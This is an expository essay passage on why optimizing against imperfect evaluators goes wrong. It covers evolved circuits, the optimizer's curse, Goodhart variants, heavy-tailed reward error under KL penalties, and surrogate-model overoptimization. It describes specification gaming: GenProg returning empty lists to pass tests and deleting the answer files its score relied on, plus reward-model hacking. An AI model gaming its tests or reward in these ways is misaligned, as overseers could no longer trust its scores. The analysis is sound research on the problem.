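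This case is a solver error because the energy model was wrong about the winning candidate, which put atoms in the same place. Real atoms repel one another strongly when something forces them together, so the true energy of this arrangement would be enormous, and a search using correct energies would have rejected it without any additional rule. One could instead blame a missing rule that atoms may not overlap, which would make this an incomplete specification like the lens. The model was reliable for plausible arrangements, and no physicist would have used it for this one. Its intended use explains the error, but the score was still wrong.

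The Buckingham potential, a common formula for the energy of two atoms at a distance r, shows how a good model can fail in this way. The formula is A·exp(−Br) − C/r⁶, where the first term represents repulsion, the second represents attraction, and engineers fit the constants A, B and C to known materials. It can be accurate at ordinary distances. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the computed energy falls towards minus infinity. Punch's physicists may have used a different formula, but impossible arrangements will score best under any model with this flaw.

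Feldt's simulator had a programming bug, while the carbon model was used outside the range its makers had vetted. The carbon case is therefore closer to a reward model scoring an answer unlike its training examples.

The physicists changed the model to keep atoms apart and ran the search again. It returned more arrangements with very low energy, which violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. This is only weak evidence against the idea that developers can fix each exploit as they find it, because the physicists gave up after one repair, whereas Sims and Cheney's group kept fixing exploits and got realistic movement.

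### A circuit that fitted one piece of silicon

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that Thompson evolved without a solver, directly on an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be reconfigured by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it 100 cells and no clock or timing components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

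For each candidate, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and compared the average output voltages for the two frequencies. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each and took two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages.

Physical measurements can also be flawed, as Thompson's score was at first. The instrument that averaged the voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a useless circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this with two calibration constants that differ by about 0.7%.

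A digital model treats each cell as a switch that is either on or off and affects other cells only through wires. Real cells are groups of transistors that pass through intermediate voltages and can disturb their neighbours. Thompson fixed cells' outputs at constant values to see which ones affected the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 did, and some of them had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that the cells interacted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, both of which a digital simulation would leave out.

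The circuit was less fragile than retellings often suggest. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. At 43 °C, with a light bulb beside the chip, and at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open, the output was wrong a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues, however, write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

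He also moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Layzell (1998) says in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. That may be fair if any wrong output counts as failure, but it suggests a much bigger loss than 7%. The circuit also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same type.

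Thompson's score was accurate for the silicon on which he measured it, so the circuit did not exploit a solver error. It fell short only on other silicon. To address this, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He was not certain that this would work, since no set of tests could cover every combination of conditions.

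Simulated parts can cause the same overfitting. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain most simulators set at 350. In real BC109s it ranges from 200 to 800. A circuit that needs a gain of exactly 350 may therefore work as simulated with one transistor and fail with the next. Such a failure comes from simulating only one example of the part, not from a miscalculation.

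### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the original account of the circuit in the Salon story. They wanted a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. They built candidates from ten transistors joined by programmable switches and measured each one for about 2 milliseconds. The score rewarded a strong output and a steady frequency near the target. Layzell had found that transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, so to start the search he gave credit for output strength even when the signal was only noise.

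Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

The signal was real, so a perfect measurement would have confirmed its strength and frequency. But the score did not depend on whether the circuit generated the signal itself, so the specification was incomplete. Bird and Layzell had excluded one outside signal, the 50 hertz mains hum, by ignoring frequencies below 60 hertz. The circuits also depended on computers that happened to be in the room, which is a physical quirk. The evolved radio therefore had two of the three faults, but no solver error.

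The successful oscillators had quirks too. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he disconnected the oscilloscope, because current had been flowing to ground through it.

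### How much weight the anecdotes can carry

Only the aircraft controllers, the swimmers, the soft robots and the carbon atoms support the first section's argument about errors in evaluators, so sorting the cases narrows the precedent for AI. The lens and the toppling towers show instead that people forget to specify things they want. Thompson's circuit and the oscillators show that a search can fit accidents of its test conditions even when every score is accurate.

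Lehman and colleagues selected their anecdotes for surprise, so the collection does not show how often any of the three faults occurs. It also gives little indication of their usual size, because a solver error that inflated a score by 3% would not be surprising enough to include. Lehman and colleagues think, from experience rather than a count, that misspecified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise. If they are right, solver errors are a minority even among the memorable failures.

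Most of the accounts come from people who took part in the work, so they are better evidence than hearsay, but some details are unreliable. The collection places Feldt's system on an aircraft carrier, while his own paper describes a runway. Thompson did not co-write the collection, and it overstates his experiment most clearly. The carbon story gives no energies and does not identify the second law that the results broke. These problems don't change how the cases should be classified, but they limit what the cases can show about the size of the errors.

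### The same faults in AI systems

A single reward model can have all three faults. If it gives a high score to an answer that the human raters would have rejected, it has mispredicted their preferences, which corresponds to a solver error. If the raters prefer a false answer because it sounds confident, the model may predict their preference accurately, but the specification was incomplete because the developers wanted true answers and collected only preferences. If the raters were a small group with unusual tastes, and the answer pleases them but few other people, the developers have overfitted to that group, much as Thompson's search overfitted to one chip.

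The three faults also need different remedies. More labels from the same raters can reduce the first, which is the equivalent of solver error, but not the other two. Catching false but persuasive answers requires checking whether they are true, and correcting for unusual tastes requires different raters. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, which removed these two faults from their experiment, so their results measure only the first.

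Evolved software can also score well by exploiting an incomplete specification, even when the score is accurate. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty code and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues describe a sorting program that GenProg "repaired" by making it always return an empty list. The tests checked only that the output was in order, which an empty list always is. When another project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none.

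Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Some high-scoring networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. Randomizing the order fixed the problem. A language model that scores well on a benchmark because of a pattern in the questions has overfitted to its test in the same way.

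One GenProg case fits none of the three categories. The score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files, and one program deleted the files. The test code then gave perfect scores to that program and the others in its generation. The scores were false, as in a solver error, but the evaluator had worked correctly until a candidate damaged it. The antenna record has no comparable case, because an antenna design is only a description that the solver reads, while a program under test can change the files its score depends on.

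## Why picking the best score also picks evaluator error

The anecdotes show that a design can win a search because of a solver error, but not how often to expect this. Two of the four premises, that search selects favourable errors and that more search eventually lowers true quality, are claims about picking the largest of many numbers, so they can be analysed mathematically. They apply equally to an evolutionary algorithm, best-of-n sampling and a person choosing from a ranked list. The first holds under very mild conditions, but the second holds only for certain kinds of error.

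### Two ways to score well

Each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, so a high score can come from either. The simplest case treats quality and error as independent, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. Then:

Expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more general version of this formula for reward models.

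Example A and the next example are constructed to show the mechanism, and neither describes a real solver. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so true quality accounts for 0.8 of the variance in scores, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.12. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.6. The winning design's true quality averages 0.8 times that, or 2.9, and the other 0.7 is error.

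More search still helps in Example A. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's average score from 1.7 to 4.3 and its average true quality from 1.4 to 3.4. The gap between them grows from 0.3 to 0.9, but 80% of each increase in average score reflects an increase in true quality.

The formula depends on independence, but the second premise requires only that the solver's errors vary among antennas of equal true gain. Among such antennas, the one with the most favourable error scores highest. Without that variation, the search may not pick a favourable error. If a solver reports exactly half of every antenna's true gain, for example, the antenna with the highest score is the best one, and its error is negative.

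### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts ran into the same problem when ranking projects by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. Here, W is the top scorer and B is the truly best candidate.

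1. W's true quality is no higher than B's.
2. W's score is at least as high as B's.
3. So the amount by which W's score exceeds its true quality is at least the amount by which B's does.
4. If scores are right on average for every candidate, B's excess averages zero, so W's averages zero or more.

The proof assumes that errors are random, but it does not require normal distributions or independent errors. A solver, however, makes the same error every time it evaluates the same design, so the average has to run over the errors it might have had. The theorem therefore describes what to expect before anyone knows where the solver is wrong.

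Smith and Winkler also calculated the size of the effect. When options have identical true values and independent estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of three estimates is on average 0.85 too high, and the highest of ten is 1.54 too high. Identical options are the worst case, because any difference between their estimates is error. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and reported that disappointment is larger, and shrinks more slowly as the true values move apart, than they had first said.

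Shared errors weaken the optimizer's curse. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks that option. If the errors are always identical, the chosen option is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so its estimate is correct on average. Evolved designs are closely related and probably share many solver errors, so a run that scores 600,000 of them may offer far fewer chances for a lucky error than 600,000 designs with independent errors would.

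Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards that expectation. In Example A, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. The same candidate still wins, but its score no longer leads people to expect too much of it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, recalls its author's own paper, which came out a year after Smith and Winkler's, overlapped heavily with it and used a similar Bayesian analysis. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that the correction needs probability distributions for the true values and the errors, and he asks where they come from.

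### Rare large errors

Example B keeps the ordinary designs of Example A but makes one design in 1,000 faulty. Faulty designs have a true quality around −5 (standard deviation 1), and the evaluator is almost useless for them because its error has a standard deviation of 10. Most of them score too low to be selected, but about one in five has an error large enough to raise its score above 3.6, the average winning score among 1,000 ordinary designs.

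The table gives averages for the winner when candidates are drawn at random.

| Candidates | A: score | A: true quality | B: chance a faulty design wins | B: score | B: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2% | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 18% | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 83% | 10.7 | −3.4 |

A search of 1,000 candidates contains one faulty design on average, and a faulty design has about a 20% chance of beating the best ordinary one. The chance that a faulty design wins the search is slightly lower, at 18%, because some searches contain no faulty design and others contain several. A search of 10,000 candidates contains about ten faulty designs, and at least one of them is likely to get a large favourable error.

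True quality peaks at about 2.15, after roughly 200 candidates. With more candidates, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is overoptimization as defined earlier. One randomly drawn candidate has an average true quality of almost exactly 0, so searching 10,000 candidates does much worse than not searching at all.

An ordinary check of the evaluator would probably miss the problem. The correlation between score and true quality is 0.89 in Example A and 0.86 in Example B. A team that measured 100 randomly chosen designs would find no faulty ones about 90% of the time.

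The winner's true quality can decline even if the faulty designs are as good on average as the others and only their errors are unusual. In that case, it is about 1.4, 2.2, 2.1 and 0.3 at the four search sizes. At the largest size, selection depends almost entirely on error, so the winner is little better than a design picked at random. In Example B, the winner is worse than random because the large errors belong to bad designs.

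Someone who knew all the numbers in Example B could avoid the harm by picking the design that scores closest to 3.9. Expected true quality rises with the score until about that point, where it reaches 2.9, and then falls steeply. A design that scores 5 has an expected true quality of about −1.3, and one that scores 6 is almost certainly faulty. But choosing 3.9 as the target requires knowing about the faulty class, which the 100-design check would probably not have found.

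Because this example draws designs at random, it probably understates how often evolutionary search produces faulty ones. Once a faulty design becomes a parent, its offspring may be faulty too, which would raise the share of faulty designs well above one in 1,000. How often a real search produces them also depends on where they lie in the design space.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

Both examples are usually described as cases of Goodhart's law, but they call for different responses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail.

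In the regressional effect, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, as in Example A. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest of the four effects and also the most fundamental, because nobody can avoid it while the measure is inexact.

In the *extremal* type, selection moves to a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Example B fits this type because a large search draws most of its winners from the class where the score is nearly meaningless. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simplified model may omit terms that were small in the cases its makers observed, which may be what happened with the overlapping carbon atoms. Or the relationship may change at a boundary, as it did when the braking force overflowed in Feldt's simulator.

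In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on one does not change the other as expected. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind, and the windmills slow the wind. Gao and colleagues suggest an example for reward models: if longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers run longer, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

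In the adversarial case, an agent with its own goals responds to the proxy and undermines it. The standard example is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The Bayesian correction deals with regressional failures. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search grows. With 100 candidates, the winner's true quality in Example B is only 0.15 lower than in Example A, which is little help in predicting what happens with 10,000.

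*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional type does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition broad enough to include it may be too broad. This objection has some force here, because Goodhart's 1975 wording concerns a statistical regularity that collapses under pressure, and nothing collapses in Example A. Citing Goodhart's law for any imperfect proxy makes ordinary disappointment sound like evidence of the decline that the fourth premise requires.

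### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Theoretical work since 2024 largely explains which errors cause a decline like the one in Example B. Most of it concerns the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, they become rare very fast. In a heavy-tailed one, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a single extreme value can dominate a sample.

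El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails make harm more likely.

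Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens to average true quality among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold, as the threshold rises. If error is independent of quality and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound. If error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, average true quality returns to that of an unselected candidate. The variant of Example B in which faulty designs are as good as the others behaves like this over the sizes in the table. (Its error is a mixture of two normal distributions, so it is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Much larger searches would make very slow progress again.)

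Their main result concerns a common safeguard. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. The aim is to stay near outputs on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed reward can defeat this. For example, suppose that the starting model has a chance of 1/t² of producing an output with a reward above t:

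- A model trained to produce a reward of 1,000 once in 100 outputs gains 10 on average, at a KL cost of about 0.09.
- A model that produces a reward of 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs gains the same 10, at a cost of about 0.0002.

With normally distributed rewards (standard deviation 1), the first of these changes alone would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. With heavy-tailed rewards, a model can stay extremely close to its starting point and still earn an enormous reward from a few absurd outputs, while its true quality barely changes. The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will always find one. They also note that a light-tailed or bounded reward rules such models out.

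Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The rewards looked roughly normal in most tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-reward text found only sequences so improbable that using them would add a great deal of KL divergence and almost no reward. This suggests that the error is light-tailed, and by their theorem, light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause a decline in quality. Gao and colleagues did measure a decline, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably because error and quality are not independent, since outputs with large error also tend to be poor.

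A small example in their paper shows how much it matters whether errors depend on quality. True quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is exactly right about candidates whose quality lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and within that range its errors are normal with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre candidates can get inflated scores. Selecting candidates that score above 1.5 gives an average true quality of about 0.7, and selecting those above 3 gives about 0.3. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the threshold keeps rising, but the limit works out to 1, because the better mediocre candidates need smaller errors to reach a very high score. Either way the gain is limited, whereas with independent errors it would have no limit.

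### Errors that cannot cause a decline

Three changes to Example B protect the search, and each depends on something an engineer would have to know.

If an evaluator's error never exceeds δ in either direction, the highest-scoring candidate's true quality is at most 2δ below that of the best candidate. The winner's true quality is at least its score minus δ. Its score is at least the best candidate's score, which is at least the best candidate's true quality minus δ. This holds for any number of candidates, even if the errors depend on quality, but it is useful only if δ is small compared with the differences that matter. A δ of 0.5 limits the loss to 1, but a δ of 20 limits it only to 40, which is too loose to be useful. Some evaluators, such as the Buckingham potential, have no such bound on their errors.

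Capping the score is easier than bounding the error, but the two aren't equivalent. Suppose the engineers in Example B treat every score above 3 as equal and choose among those designs at random. The winner's true quality then averages about 2.3 however large the search, slightly better than the best an uncapped search achieves. If they set the cap at 4, more than half of the designs at the cap are faulty, and the average in a very large search is about −0.9. Choosing a good cap therefore requires some idea of the score above which faulty designs become common. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can itself misspecify the objective. For example, a trading program with capped rewards gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

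If an evaluator's errors only lower scores, the winning design is at least as good as its score. Adding candidates to the search can only raise this minimum. However, the search may pass over excellent designs that the evaluator underrates. The NASA group moved towards this kind of evaluator by scoring each antenna several times with small random changes and keeping the worst result, but a solver error that favoured every version of an antenna would still have raised its score.

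If the search can't generate the faulty class, Example B becomes Example A and more search keeps helping. Linden's advice to choose an encoding that cannot produce invalid antennas is meant to achieve this. Making faulty designs rarer gives only partial protection. If one design in a million were faulty instead of one in 1,000, a faulty design would win a search of 10,000 candidates only about 0.2% of the time, but that chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

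### Whether a strong optimizer must fail

Example A does not support the stronger claim that enough optimization ruins any imperfect proxy, and the theorems above support it only under certain conditions. Two papers from 2026 examine how much information about the true goal an evaluator needs before optimizing against it is safe or useful.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model a language model's possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of responses, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the trained model may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point. The improvement in true reward is then at most

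σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Beyond a certain point, letting the model move further doesn't help without more comparisons, and even many more comparisons help little. With σ and p both equal to 1, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the bound on improvement only from 4.2 to 5.2. The bound applies to every way of using the comparisons, including those that never train a reward model. But it only limits improvement, so true quality could level off rather than fall.

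Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that performance can fall below the starting point. They assume that the objective rewards outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them, and that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes the proxy exactly. They define catastrophe relative to an agent that acts without any information, which is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable robot maximizing an arbitrary objective is likely to do much worse, because it would rearrange the world in some arbitrary way.

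To stay above a chosen safety level, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true goal. That minimum is the product of two numbers. The first is the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The second grows because the designer cannot know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so must specify enough safe ones that some will be available. If rewards run from −1 to 1, the safety level is 0.5, and maximizing an uninformed objective gives a figure near 0.01, the first number is about 2.3 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the proxy would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 for their experiments.

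If the chance were one in 1,000 instead, 2,300 comparisons might be enough, so the number needed depends heavily on that probability. The basic theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Real reward models do generalize, though imperfectly. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information stays huge because similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. That is doubtful for broad groups. If "the power grid stays up" counts as one group, some outcome in it is almost always within reach, and the required information becomes small. The theorem holds within its own model, but it doesn't establish their claim that the results apply to any objective current AI development produces.

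Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually patch an objective against any particular failure once they have identified it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. A highly capable agent might reach a catastrophic one before anyone has seen it.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimization that does better than none. Example B follows this pattern, with the best stopping point at around 200 candidates. The theorem does not provide a way to find that point, and the scores in Example B don't reveal it, because they keep rising as true quality falls.

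## Whether errors gather where the evaluator is least tested

The faulty designs in Example B lay scattered at random, so a search found one only by trying many candidates. The third premise describes a worse case, in which errors are largest outside the tested region (the set of candidates used to check or fit the evaluator) and search moves there. Either of these two claims can be true without the other.

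A search for high scores avoids unfamiliar designs if the evaluator underrates them, however large the errors are. It may also miss such designs because it stops early or uses an encoding that cannot produce them. Even when a search finds an unfamiliar design, the evaluator may be accurate. Linden's crooked-wire antennas resembled no conventional antenna, yet the six-wire one behaved almost as NEC2 had predicted.

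Search is generally likely to leave the tested region, because that region is a small part of the design space when a design has many parameters. Placing the joints of a seven-wire antenna takes about 21 numbers. If the tested designs span 90% of the range of each number, they cover at most 11% of the possible designs, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 21 times is 0.11. With 60 numbers, they cover at most 0.2%. Search does not sample this space evenly, and an evolutionary algorithm that starts from existing designs moves away from them only in small steps. But people usually search to beat the existing designs, and a much better design is likely to look different.

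### What counts as tested for a physics solver

How strange a design looks to a person is a poor guide to the size of the solver's error. Engineers can often list in advance where a solver's approximations break, as they did for NEC2, so the solver's tested region is wider than the set of shapes somebody has built. No person would draw a crooked-wire antenna, but it is a few thin, straight wires joined at their ends, which is the kind of structure NEC2 handles. Carbon atoms placed at a single point are a very simple arrangement, yet they are far outside the range of the energy model.

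The lists of a solver's limits have gaps, though, because they come from experience, and engineers mostly check solvers against the conventional designs they have built and measured. If no conventional design breaks an approximation, nobody may notice that the approximation exists. Structural engineers discovered one such gap through optimization.

### Checkerboards in structural optimization

In topology optimization, a computer decides where to put material in a part. An engineer might divide the outline of a beam into thousands of small squares, called finite elements, allow enough material to fill half of them, and ask for the stiffest arrangement. The usual method, which is not evolutionary, computes how much the stiffness would change if each element had slightly more material, moves material to where it helps most, and repeats. The evaluator is a finite element program, which computes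 how far certain points of each element, called nodes, move under the load.

Many of the resulting parts contained regions where solid and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. These regions came from an error in computing stiffness, but according to *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998), engineers once took them for some sort of optimal microstructure. That was a reasonable guess, because adding more and smaller holes without changing the amount of material generally makes a structure more efficient. This is why a beam divided into 5,400 elements comes out much more intricate than the same beam divided into 600.

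The simplest square element has a node at each corner, and its edges always stay straight. Suppose the program stretches a checkerboard evenly, so that every node moves as it would in a solid plate. Each node joins two diagonally opposite solid squares, which pull on it with equal and opposite forces, so the node stays in balance. Every solid square is strained as it would be in a solid plate, and since half the squares are solid, the computed stiffness is half that of a solid plate in every direction.

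The true stiffness is zero, because squares that touch only at a corner have no contact area to transmit force. No real arrangement of half the material could match the computed stiffness either. Parallel strips, for example, have half the stiffness of a solid plate along their length but none across it.

Designs that exploited the error also had a large advantage over legitimate ones. A popular scheme lets each element have a density between 0 and 1 and sets its stiffness to the density raised to a power P, which discourages partly filled elements that nobody could manufacture. With P = 3, an evenly half-filled region has a computed stiffness 12.5% that of solid material. Arranging the same material as a checkerboard raises the computed stiffness to 50%, so the optimizer fills the part with checkerboards.

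Both halves of premise 3 hold here. Four-node elements work well for ordinary parts, where solid material extends across many elements, and fail where solid and empty elements alternate like a checkerboard. No engineer would have drawn such a part, so tests on ordinary parts would not have revealed the error, but the optimizer produced one. Dividing each square of the finished design into many small elements would expose the error, because the corners could then deform. Dividing the beam more finely before the search doesn't help, because the optimizer then builds a finer checkerboard.

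Sigmund and Petersson review several cures, and these act in different places.

- Elements with eight or nine nodes improve the evaluator, at a substantial cost in computing time. With the density scheme they prevent checkerboards only if P is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. If that is the point at which a checkerboard and a half-filled region compute as equally stiff, even the better elements give the checkerboard about a fifth of the stiffness of solid material.
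- A filter changes the search. It replaces each element's computed benefit from extra material with a weighted average over the element and its neighbours, so the optimizer no longer favours one square strongly over the next.
- A limit on the perimeter, the total length of all edges and holes, excludes finely divided designs altogether.
- Smoothing the final picture removes the checkerboard from view and leaves the faulty computation in place. Many commercial programs did this automatically, and Sigmund and Petersson advise against it.

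Sigmund and Petersson (1998) considered filters and perimeter limits the most promising, so they preferred to restrict the search rather than rely on a better evaluator. This restriction also excludes fine perforations that would be real improvements. The filter had no theoretical backing at the time, and they warned that rules of this kind may produce "pictures that people want to see". Bourdin (2001) later gave a full mathematical justification of filtering for the basic problem of finding the stiffest structure.

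### Climbing a model fitted to past designs

For a learned surrogate model, the tested region is the data to which engineers fitted it. The research field that deals most directly with the consequences is offline model-based optimization. "Offline" means that nobody can measure new designs during the search. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe the basic method:

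1. Collect designs whose quality somebody has already measured.
2. Train a neural network to predict quality from the design, by minimizing the average squared error on those examples.
3. Start from a design and repeatedly change it in the direction in which the predicted quality rises fastest.
4. After a fixed number of steps, submit the result for a real test.

In an invented example, a design has one adjustable dimension, x, and its true quality is 6x − x², which is highest at x = 3. A team measures designs with x between 0 and 2 and fits a straight line to them, 4x + 0.67. The line explains 98% of the variation in quality, and its error never exceeds 0.7 in the data.

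| x | Predicted quality | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (edge of the data) | 8.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 8 |
| 6 | 24.7 | 0 |

If each step of the climb raises x by 1, the first step beyond the data reaches the best possible design. The second step loses that gain, and after the fourth the design is worthless. The prediction still rises by 4 at every step.

The prediction error misleads the search here only where it reverses the ranking of designs. At x = 3 the prediction is 3.7 too high, but the line still ranks every design up to that point correctly. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that the search depends on ranking designs correctly, especially the best ones, while the usual training method penalizes errors in the predicted values. It identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant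 source of error in these searches. For premise 3, this means that large errors outside the tested region matter only if they change which design scores higher.

Real surrogates have thousands or millions of adjustable weights and can behave much more erratically than a straight line. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, explain that a tiny change to the weights can greatly alter predictions away from the data. There are no training examples there to distinguish between models that fit the data equally well. Errors also accumulate during optimization, according to *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026), because each step relies on a prediction slightly further from the data than the last. Kim and colleagues call the result "objective hacking", by analogy with reward hacking.

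### How large the gap becomes

Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025) measured the effect in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, using a problem with a known answer. When fluid flows through porous ground, the pressure at each point depends on how permeable the ground is everywhere. The search must find a permeability map that produces a target pressure map. A conventional solver can compute the pressures accurately. They trained a neural network on 6,000 examples to imitate the solver, then searched against the network.

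Write F(a) for the true pressure map of a design a, S(a) for the surrogate's prediction, u for the target, and Δ(a) = F(a) − S(a) for the surrogate's error. The true squared distance from the target then splits into three parts:

‖F(a) − u‖² = ‖S(a) − u‖² + 2⟨S(a) − u, Δ(a)⟩ + ‖Δ(a)‖²

The angle brackets multiply two maps point by point and add up the results. The search can measure and reduce only the first part. If it reduces that part to zero, so that S(a) equals u, the second part also vanishes and the remaining error is ‖Δ(a)‖², the surrogate's own error at the chosen design. Further search against the surrogate cannot reveal or reduce that error.

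The table gives the true error, as a fraction of the target, of the designs that four kinds of search found. In the first set of problems, permeability varies continuously and has no upper limit. In the second, it takes only two values, 4 and 12.

| Search against the surrogate | Continuous permeability | Two-valued permeability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient from a random start | 0.876 | 0.052 |
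| Follow the gradient from a generated, realistic start | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Random sampling guided by the surrogate | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Follow the gradient among realistic designs only | 0.023 | 0.011 |

In the worst case, the pressure map missed the target by 0.876 of the target's own size, and the largest error at any single point was 757, compared with 0.24 for the best method. Yang and colleagues tabulate only the true errors. But if the gradient search worked as intended, the surrogate's prediction for the design was close to the target, so nearly all of the 0.876 is a gap between predicted and true performance.

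The first two rows differ only in where the search began, and starting from a realistic design cut the error more than sixfold. This supports both claims for this problem, since the surrogate was far more wrong about designs unlike its examples, and a search that began among such designs stayed among them. Sampling did much better than following the gradient, though it took about 20 times as long as the best method. So whether a search ends in a bad region depends on the search procedure as well as the evaluator.

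The second column is a reason not to generalize, because with two-valued permeability even the worst method missed by only about 5%. This may be because the two-valued maps stay between fixed limits, which leaves the search fewer ways to reach extremes.

### Keeping the search near the data

The standard remedy is to keep the search close to designs on which the surrogate is reliable. In the last row of the table, a second network, trained to generate realistic permeability maps, produced every candidate, and the gradient search could change only that network's input.

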